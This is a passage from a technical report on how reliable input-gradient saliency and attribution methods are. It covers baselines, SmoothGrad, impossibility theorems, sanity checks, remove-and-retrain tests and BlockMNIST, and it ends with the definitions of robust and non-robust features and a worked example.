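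The choice of baseline makes a large practical difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scores attribution maps for 500 ImageNet photographs by inserting and deleting the highlighted pixels. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero baseline, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Expected gradients averages over many baselines drawn from the data, which *FRInGe* (2026) credits with more stable results, but the user still has to choose which data to draw from.

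*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because choosing one makes clear which question the attribution is meant to answer. It also warns about baselines that could never occur, such as the average state of a physical system that never passes through its average. Similarly, an average photograph is a grey blur, and the network's behaviour on it may have little to do with its behaviour on real photographs. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they want researchers to report them alongside every map.

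### Steep slopes that go nowhere

The function $0.1 \sin(100x)$ never leaves the range from −0.1 to 0.1, yet its slope, $10 \cos(100x)$, reaches 10. Suppose that a model computes

$$f(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(100x)$$

Over any long stretch, the output rises by about 1 per unit of $x$, but the slope at a single point can be anything from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalize this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding a wave of height $\epsilon$ and frequency $m$ to a model's loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change a derivative by $m\epsilon$, and $m$ can be arbitrarily large.

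Integrated gradients works well on this example. From a baseline of 0 to $x = 1$ it gives 0.95, because completeness makes the attribution equal the total change in the output, and the wiggles mostly cancel along the path.

There is some evidence that real networks have slopes like these. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built networks that take one number and return one number, with random weights and 200 neurons per layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slopes at neighbouring inputs were similar. With 24 layers, the plot looked like static. The reason lies in the rectifier, a neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A typical input switches on half the neurons in each layer, but two typical inputs have only a quarter of them in common. The slope is a sum over all paths through neurons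 that are switched on, and each extra layer halves the correlation between the slopes at the two inputs. After $L$ layers it is

$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Most modern image classifiers are residual networks, in which skip connections add each layer's input back to its output, and there the correlation can fall much more slowly. The theory predicts 0.7 for a 100-layer residual network that scales down each layer's contribution to a tenth, and 0.1 for one that doesn't scale it down. All of this concerns networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering.

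For a trained network, the evidence comes from Smilkov and colleagues. They moved an ImageNet photograph a very short way in a random direction, so short that the start and end looked identical and the network classified every image in between correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still swung widely. They reasoned that an average over nearby images would be more meaningful than the gradient at one image, and proposed SmoothGrad:

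$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\eta_k$ is a fresh draw of random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. In the sine example, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ would bring the expected slope back to almost exactly 1. But averaging 50 samples would still leave a random error of about 1, as large as the slope itself, so the method works only if real networks have milder wiggles than this example.

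The case for SmoothGrad rested on how its maps looked. Smilkov and colleagues examined 200 random images and found the smoothed maps more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledged that the noisy maps might be faithful. Scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and smoothing would then hide that. This is a serious possibility in the dispute over non-robust features, because an attacker on CIFAR-10 may change each pixel by about 3% of its range, while SmoothGrad adds noise several times as large. It may therefore average away some of the slopes that the attacker uses.

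The noise that SmoothGrad adds also pushes bright and dark pixels outside the valid range, where the network has never seen data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise remaining in the maps to these out-of-range samples. SmoothGrad also doesn't help with saturation. In the first example, at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never reaches the sloping part of the function, so the average gradient is still 0.

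### Logits that move together

Another problem affects any map based on a logit, including the original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this amount can differ from image to image. Adding a function $g(x)$ to every logit therefore preserves the probabilities but shifts each logit's gradient by $\nabla g$. Suppose a two-class model has logits $z_1 = 3a$ and $z_2 = 0$, where $a$ is one pixel and the model ignores another pixel, $b$. The gradient of $z_1$ is 3 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Adding $50b$ to both logits changes none of the probabilities, but it raises the gradient for $b$ to 50, so the map for the first class now shows $b$ as by far the most important pixel.

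*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes such an alteration to a full-sized network, the standard ImageNet classifier VGG19. Afterward, heatmaps computed from the logits at the last convolutional layer highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

This problem can also arise in networks that no one has tampered with. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between logits, so standard training does not directly constrain the part they share, $g$, and a logit's gradient map mixes that part with the part that decides the label. The gradients of the probability and the loss do not depend on $g$, but they shrink towards zero when the network is confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate them. The gradient of the difference between two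 logits, $z_c - z_k$, avoids both problems because $g$ cancels and the softmax is not used. It shows what favours class $c$ over class $k$, which is a narrower question than most people have in mind when they look at a saliency map.

Logit gradients often outline the object, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits also act as a rough model of the images. On this reading, $e^{z_i(x)}$ is proportional to how common the image $x$ is among images of class $i$, so the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class.

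To test this idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding a term to the loss that made the implied image model either better or worse. They then generated images by repeatedly raising a class's logit. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of images from an ordinary network, 73% from the networks with the better image model and 16% from those with the worse one. The networks with the better image model also had cleaner gradients, although their accuracy on real photographs was 72%, down from 78% for the ordinary network. The experiment supports a link between the image model and the gradients, but it doesn't establish why ordinary training would produce a decent image model. If the explanation is right, a map that clearly outlines a dog may reflect what dogs look like more than what the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

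### The impossibility theorems

Each failure so far has had at least a partial repair. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one popular family of repairs, all methods that are complete and linear, can't be used to answer some of the questions people most want to ask. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to models and fills in missing inputs from data.

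A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help. A hospital wants to know whether its X-ray model responds to a watermark. Both questions are about what happens when one feature changes by up to some amount $\delta$ while the others stay fixed.

Three functions of one input can all have $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$ but behave differently near 1. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the first rises with a slope of 5, the second falls with a slope of 5 and the third is flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ for all three. The attribution alone therefore doesn't show whether raising the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The same is true of the saturated function from the start of this section. Integrated gradients corrects its score from 0 to 1, but the new score no longer shows, as the derivative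 did, that small changes at $x = 2$ have no effect.

The theorem extends this to any number of inputs under two assumptions:

- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as a black image usually does.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Rectifier networks of moderate size are.

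Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to tell two local behaviours apart, such as rising and falling. The rule's success rates on the worst-case model of each kind add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

This result concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the derivative at least a quarter of the time, for suitable baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method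 was close to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a saliency map to learn the effect of one pixel.

The theorem doesn't apply to the raw gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always enough to determine whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. As stated, their result uses one size of change for the whole class of models, which can't work for a rich class, since a function can be flat at $x$ and start to rise just inside any fixed distance. The result holds if the size can depend on the model, but it is then little more than the definition of a derivative. For $0.1 \sin(100x)$, the change would have to be well below 0.01.

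They advise deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, one can change its pixels at random many times and watch the output. If the model's slope has a known limit, this test never reports an effect that isn't there, and the chance of missing a real one shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so random trials are impractical for a whole image. A gradient-based attack such as PGD takes less computation to test whether any small change flips the label, but it can miss changes that do.

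### Smoothness and correlated inputs

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user must know about a model for an explanation to be useful. It considers all the functions that the user thinks possible and that give the observed prediction, and calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other, randomly drawn points. If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient is informative because it determines the whole function. If the model may be linear plus wiggles, however small, the gradient is uninformative, because a wiggle confined to a tiny region around $x$ can produce any gradient there without affecting the other points. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't make the gradient informative, but also limiting how fast the slope can change does.

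This fits the examples above, where the derivative misstated importance because the slope changed between the point and the region of interest. It also means that a saliency map is more reliable when someone has separately shown that the network is smooth. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave the consequences for images to future work.

Inputs are often correlated, which can make their importance ambiguous even when the network is smooth. If two inputs carry the same information, a network can use either one, and chance in training may decide which. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once reflect each model faithfully, stay the same when the model is retrained and avoid ties. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking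 then includes ties. The average describes what models trained on the data tend to use, so it may be wrong about a particular model, such as the one installed in a hospital. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a similar ambiguity is likely in images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of single ones.

An input that is unrelated to the label can also have a large derivative if it is correlated with another input. Suppose the label $s$ is 1 or −1, $x_1 = s + n$ is a noisy measurement of it, and $x_2 = n$ is the noise alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts the label perfectly, and its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is −1, equal in size to its derivative with respect to $x_1$, even though $x_2$ has no correlation with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls inputs like $x_2$ suppressor variables and criticizes gradients,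 integrated gradients and SHAP for giving them importance. The criticism is fair if the user wants to learn which measurements are associated with the label, but the derivative correctly describes the model. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, setting $x_2$ to zero makes 31% of the model's predictions wrong, so the model relies on $x_2$ even though $x_2$ could not predict the label by itself.

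## Tests of whether input gradients show what a model uses

Researchers can check a gradient's ranking of pixels even when they don't know what a network relies on. If the gradient reflects what the network learned, erasing that learning should change the saliency map. If the brightest pixels in the map matter most for correct predictions, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing other pixels. A few experiments go further and use data or equations for which researchers know the right answer in advance.

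### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. A map that stayed the same would count against the method that produced it, because the map could not depend on what the network had learned. They tested a large ImageNet classifier and smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

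The plain gradient passed, since its maps changed as more layers became random. Guided Backprop is a variant that discards negative gradients at every rectifier on the backward pass, which gives sharper maps. It failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the input, and the image's structure dominates the product. Multiplying almost any list of numbers by an image of a digit on a black background produces something that still looks like the digit.

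Even the raw gradient of an untrained network can outline the objects in an image. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that slides one random 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a rectifier to each result and adds up the outputs. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby rectifiers are active. That pattern is the same across uniform areas but changes at edges, so the gradient map traces the edges.

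In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks. Maps from Guided Backprop, gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed recognisable digits, so someone judging by eye could have taken them for sensible explanations.

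Passing these tests is weak evidence that a map shows what the model relies on. A method that drew random static, using the weights as the seed, would also pass. The gradient at the blank corner pixels of MNIST would pass as well, because it changes whenever the weights are randomized again, even though the network never relied on those pixels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that maps might also change because random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier.

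Failing is not decisive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A trained network and a random one could both respond to the digit, and a correct method would then give similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the two should differ:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
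- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of them determining the label.

On these tasks, Guided Backprop's maps differed between trained and random networks. In the two-object tasks, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object. Yona and Greenfeld mostly judged this from example pictures, but the examples are enough to show that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on the network's weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) draws the same conclusion and attributes the original failure to particular combinations of method, network and task. The original finding still matters to anyone using Guided Backprop on ordinary photographs, where its maps looked much the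 same whether or not the network had been trained.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test removes the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how much accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on images with missing pixels, so accuracy may fall whichever pixels are removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore remove these pixels from both the training and the test images and train a new network. They call the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

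The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. The inputs were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed in that order. If the model was not retrained, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

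For photographs, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour and trained five new networks for each method and each fraction removed. As controls they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that involves no network. A gradient ranking would fail the test if removing its top pixels lowered accuracy no more than the controls did. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

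| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Sobel filter | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |

The gradient did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets at every fraction removed. Integrated gradients also did worse than random with 90% removed. SmoothGrad did well only in a version that squares each noisy gradient before averaging.

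The gradient did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative. Strongly negative derivatives came last and those near zero fell in the middle, so removing the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative derivatives. Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels reached 57.5% accuracy and networks trained on only the bottom 10% reached 56.1%, while a random 10% gave about 38%. When the team squared the derivatives before ranking, the gradient did slightly better than random. Squaring gives the same order as taking absolute values, as ordinary saliency maps do, so this small advantage applies to them too.

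ROAR scores also depend on how the removed pixels are arranged, not just on how well they were ranked. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed, although neither mask used any information about a model. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a large rectangle can remove the whole bird.

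Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from various methods before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, but it lowered accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another kind of smoothing improved the score in 74. These results weaken the case for squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, so its large lead may come partly from the shape of the regions it removes.

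The pattern of missing pixels can also reveal the label. If the missing pixels trace the outline of a bird, a retrained network can learn to recognise the species from that outline. Song's team credits Rong and colleagues with identifying this problem in 2022 and proposing a variant of ROAR to reduce it. Blurring also improved scores on that variant in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Keeping the top or the bottom pixels

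Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the comparison. They ranked pixels by the absolute size of the logit's derivative and made two datasets, one keeping only the top fraction $k$ of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom fraction $k$. They set all other pixels to zero, trained new networks on each dataset, and took the difference in test accuracy:

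$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score counts against the gradient, because it means pixels with small derivatives predict the label better than those with large ones.

The results depended on the network and the data. The score was positive at every fraction $k$ below 100% for simple fully connected networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It was mostly no better than for a random ranking when the same kind of network was used on pictures of clothing. The score was negative at every $k$ below 40% for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The team found the same pattern when they differentiated the loss instead of the logit.

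Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the perturbation budget used in training. On house numbers with $k$ at 10%, their scores were roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of standard networks.

DiffROAR uses absolute values, so it avoids the earlier experiment's problem with signs. It still measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The top and bottom pixels may also form masks of different shapes, which could affect the scores. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that they could not use real photographs to settle whether input gradients show what a network uses unless they knew which features it had learned, so they built a dataset for which they did know.

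### A digit in one of two places

Each image in BlockMNIST consists of two square blocks, one above the other, in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the label. The trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. The networks therefore relied on the digit, and a gradient map that highlighted the other block would misrepresent what they used.

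For standard networks, the maps highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was marking places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they called feature leakage. To test this, they made a version with the digit always on top. The gradients of standard networks trained on that version highlighted the digit and suppressed the other block. Both versions contained the lines, so the lines themselves were not the problem.

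A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. A model can classify every input correctly with the score

$$s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

If the signal is in position 3, only $x_3$ contributes to the score, because the other four terms are zero. But the derivative is 1 for all five, because a signal in any of those positions would change the score by the same amount. The gradient correctly leaves out the last five numbers, which never affect the score, but it does not show which of the first five produced the score for this input.

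Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Among the classifiers that separate the two classes by the largest possible margin, at least one has a gradient that is the same size at every position where a signal could appear and zero everywhere else. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern on the ten-number data, though the theorem does not guarantee that training finds this classifier.

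Gradient × input would solve the ten-number problem, since it multiplies the four irrelevant derivatives by zero. It would not necessarily help on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains drawn lines. In both cases the gradient correctly measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Drawing part of a digit in the uninformative block might change the output, but this does not mean the model relies on that block in the original image. Real photographs also show objects in varying positions, so leakage may help explain the negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though the experiments do not establish this.

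The input gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. They also highlighted the right position in the ten-number data when the team trained the networks against changes of up to 0.35 in each number, enough to reverse the sign of the simple sum above.

### A system with known equations

In August 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compared explanations with derivatives calculated from physics. The researchers used the Lorenz-63 system, a much-simplified model of convection that is famous for its chaotic behaviour:

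$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

They trained a network to predict all three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999. They then used the known equations to calculate how a small change in each variable would affect the true future state, and compared these derivatives with the network's gradients. For attribution methods, they built matching references by weighting the true derivatives by the state or averaging them along a path from a baseline.

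Sensitivity and attribution methods produced different scores. The gradient's signed scores had almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.02) with those of gradient × input and similar methods. With one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation excluded, the absolute values of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for the same kind of method, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the reference built for the other kind. A low correlation with the wrong reference would therefore be weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

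The network's explanations matched the Lorenz equations least where its forecasts were best. The Lorenz system moves around two lobes. Small changes grow quickly in the region between the lobes, where forecast errors were larger but the explanations matched the equations more closely. Small changes grow slowly inside the lobes, so a network can have the wrong derivatives there and still forecast well.

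This comparison tests the network more than it tests the gradient. The gradient is the exact derivative of the function the network has learned, so a mismatch with physics means the network has learned the wrong slopes. The same paper describes a larger case, in which Tian and colleagues (2026) compared the derivatives of GraphCast, a neural weather model, with those of a conventional weather model. GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too high.

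### Three rankings for one air-quality model

Wang, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision*, applied three importance measures to a single network. The network turns coarse forecasts of fine-particle pollution over Europe into maps with a resolution of about one kilometre, using additional data on buildings, population, land use, elevation, wind and satellite measurements. Each kind of data forms one or more input channels. On one validation region, the team calculated:

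- **Ablation importance:** the increase in error when they set a channel to zero.
- **Permutation importance:** the increase in error when they shuffled a channel between examples, so that its values remained realistic but no longer belonged to the right place and time.
- **Gradient importance:** the average absolute derivative of the squared error with respect to the channel, as a share of the total over all channels.

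Ablation and permutation both ranked the coarse pollution forecast and the building data highest. Both gave slightly negative scores to population and the satellite measurements, meaning the network did a little better without them. The gradient gave a noticeable share of the importance to most channels.

Wang and colleagues explain that a channel can strongly affect the output while adding only noise or redundant information. They say the gradient shows which channels the model relies on most, regardless of how those channels affect error. This report uses "reliance" to refer to correct predictions, and ablation and permutation come closer to measuring that.

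The comparison is harder to interpret because the gradient score does not correct for the scale of each channel, so it depends on how the team prepared the data. The score also uses the gradient of the squared error, which is the gradient of the output multiplied by twice the prediction error. It therefore gives more weight to places where the network's error was larger, and none to places where the error was zero. The comparison covers a single region and includes no retraining, so it illustrates how the rankings can differ but does not show how often they do.

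### Gradients in language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbering is arbitrary, so tokens 500 and 501 need not be related, and a derivative with respect to the token number would be meaningless.

The model begins by looking up each token in a table that gives it a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called its embedding. The rest of the computation is differentiable, so a backward pass can find the derivative of an output, such as the logit of the next token, with respect to every number in every embedding. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the result is a list $g_i$ of the same length. To get one score per token, a user has to reduce this list to a single number, commonly in one of two ways:

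$$\|g_i\|_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad g_i \cdot e_i$$

The length of a token's gradient measures sensitivity. Gradient × input is an attribution with the all-zero embedding as its implicit baseline. These two scores can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. Token A has embedding (2, 0) and gradient (0, 3), and token B has embedding (1, 1) and gradient (1, 0.5). Gradient length is 3 for A and about 1.1 for B, but gradient × input is 0 for A and 1.5 for B.

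Neither score describes a change that a user could make. An image with one pixel made slightly brighter is still an image, but a token embedding moved slightly usually corresponds to no text. For text, the gradient therefore measures sensitivity to inputs that the model never receives in normal use.

The real alternatives are other tokens. The first-order estimate for replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ is

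$$\Delta f \approx g_i \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

If the only possible replacements for token A have embeddings (5, 0) and (−1, 0.1), the estimated changes are 0 and 0.3. The gradient has a length of 3, but there are no tokens in the direction it points. A replacement is also a large step, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Making the replacement and running the model again is the reliable check. Testing every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary at one position would take 50,000 runs, whereas a single backward pass gives all the estimates. It therefore makes sense to use the gradient to choose which replacements to try.

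Some of the tests on images are harder to apply to language models. Randomising the weights works the same way for text, but removing words is harder than removing pixels, because deleting a word shifts every word after it and may leave the sentence ungrammatical. Retraining a large language model for each ranking would also be far too expensive. Leakage is plausible in language models too, since the word that decides an answer can appear almost anywhere in a prompt. But the BlockMNIST results come from small image networks and do not show how serious leakage is in a language model.

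### What removal cannot settle

When a network is not retrained, much of the accuracy it loses can come from the altered images being unfamiliar. On ImageNet, after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of pixels, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it in that form.

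Shuffling a channel has a milder form of the same problem. Each value is realistic, but the shuffled data may contain unrealistic combinations, such as a dense city at the elevation of a mountain top. For physical systems, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests changing related variables together so that the altered state remains possible. This makes the data less unusual, but the result applies to the group rather than to any single variable.

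Retraining makes the altered data familiar, but it replaces the network under study. As with the credit card data, the new network can make up for a missing input by using others that carry the same information, even if the original network relied entirely on the missing one.

The result of removing part of an input is easier to interpret when the predictions don't change. Blacking out the uninformative block in BlockMNIST also produced images unlike the training data, yet the predictions stayed the same, which is good evidence that the networks did not need that block. However, a network can still use a feature whose removal changes nothing if another feature carries the same information. For example, if a network averages two copies of a signal and predicts the sign of the average, removing either copy leaves every prediction unchanged, but removing both leaves the network guessing.

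All of these tests remove whole pixels, words or channels. A faint pattern spread across an entire photograph shares its pixels with everything else in the picture, so deleting pixels cannot remove the pattern without removing other content too.

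## Robust and non-robust features: the definitions and a worked example

Testing whether a network relies on a faint, spread-out pattern requires a definition of "feature" that doesn't refer to pixels. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from the input to a number. They sort features by how well each one correlates with the label, both on ordinary inputs and under adversarial attack.

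### Useful, robust and non-robust

They assume two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and rescale every feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Without the rescaling, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ y \cdot f(x) \right] \ge \rho$$

The product $y f(x)$ is positive when the feature's sign matches the label, so its average measures how strongly the two are correlated. A feature with a negative correlation is just as informative, because its negation $-f$ is useful.

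A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta) \right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the adversary may make to $x$, and the infimum is the lowest value those changes can produce. The infimum is taken inside the average, so the adversary knows each input's label and picks a separate change for each input.

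A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. This means the worst allowed changes make its average correlation with the label negative. A feature whose correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.01 under attack therefore still counts as robust.

Whether a useful feature is robust depends both on the data and on $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes to the input, which the researcher chooses. If no changes are allowed, every useful feature is robust, and if large enough changes are allowed, hardly any is. Researchers usually allow only changes that people would not notice, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

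These definitions describe the data and the adversary, and no model appears in them. To connect them to models, Ilyas and colleagues use their simplified classifier, which adds up weighted features, and a simple loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[ y \cdot \Big( b + \sum_f w_f f(x) \Big) \Big]$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the weight $w_f$ is $-\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, which is minus the feature's usefulness. Training therefore raises the weights of useful features, whether or not they are robust. This is a good reason to expect models to rely on non-robust features if the data contain them and the network can compute them, but only experiments can show whether trained networks do.

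Researchers still use these definitions, with small changes. For problems with several classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature for one class non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with a different class.

### Linear features

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the case where a feature is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose each input has mean zero, and write $\|a\|_\Sigma$ for the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the data. The rescaled feature is $f(x) = a^\top x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, and its worst-case correlation under a budget of $\varepsilon$ is

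$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\, \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness, and the second is the damage an adversary can do. The dual norm $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of absolute weights for an $\ell_\infty$ budget and the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an $\ell_2$ budget. The damage is large when the weights are large compared with how much the feature varies in the data, because a small change to the input can then change the feature by more than it normally varies between inputs.

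Goh applied the formula to images of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the images as features. These are patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and none stood out as useful but non-robust. Goh then built such features by combining patterns in two ways. One adds up many weak, fragile patterns, each with the sign that matches the label, an idea from earlier work by some of the same MIT group.

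### Ten thousand weak inputs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset in which everything can be calculated. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Many weak inputs each follow a normal distribution whose mean depends slightly on the label. This section uses 10,000 weak inputs, each with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1.

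The sign of a single weak input matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has mean $300y$ and standard deviation 100, so noise must shift it by more than three standard deviations to flip its sign. The sum's sign therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong input.

The best possible classifier adds up the log-odds from each input, meaning the logarithm of how much likelier its value is under $y = 1$ than under $y = -1$. For $x_1 = 1$ this is $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. For a weak input, the ratio of the two normal densities gives $2 \times 0.03 \times x_i$. The total is

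$$s(x) = 2.94\, x_1 + 0.06 \sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001} x_i$$

and the classifier predicts its sign. The table follows a typical input with $y = 1$, before and after an adversary lowers every input by 0.06.

| | Strong input | Weak inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the score for each input | 2.94 | 0.06 | |
| Contribution to the score | 2.94 | 18 | 20.9 |
| Contribution after the shift | 2.77 | −18 | −15.2 |
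| Accuracy using only these inputs | 95% | 99.87% | 99.95% |

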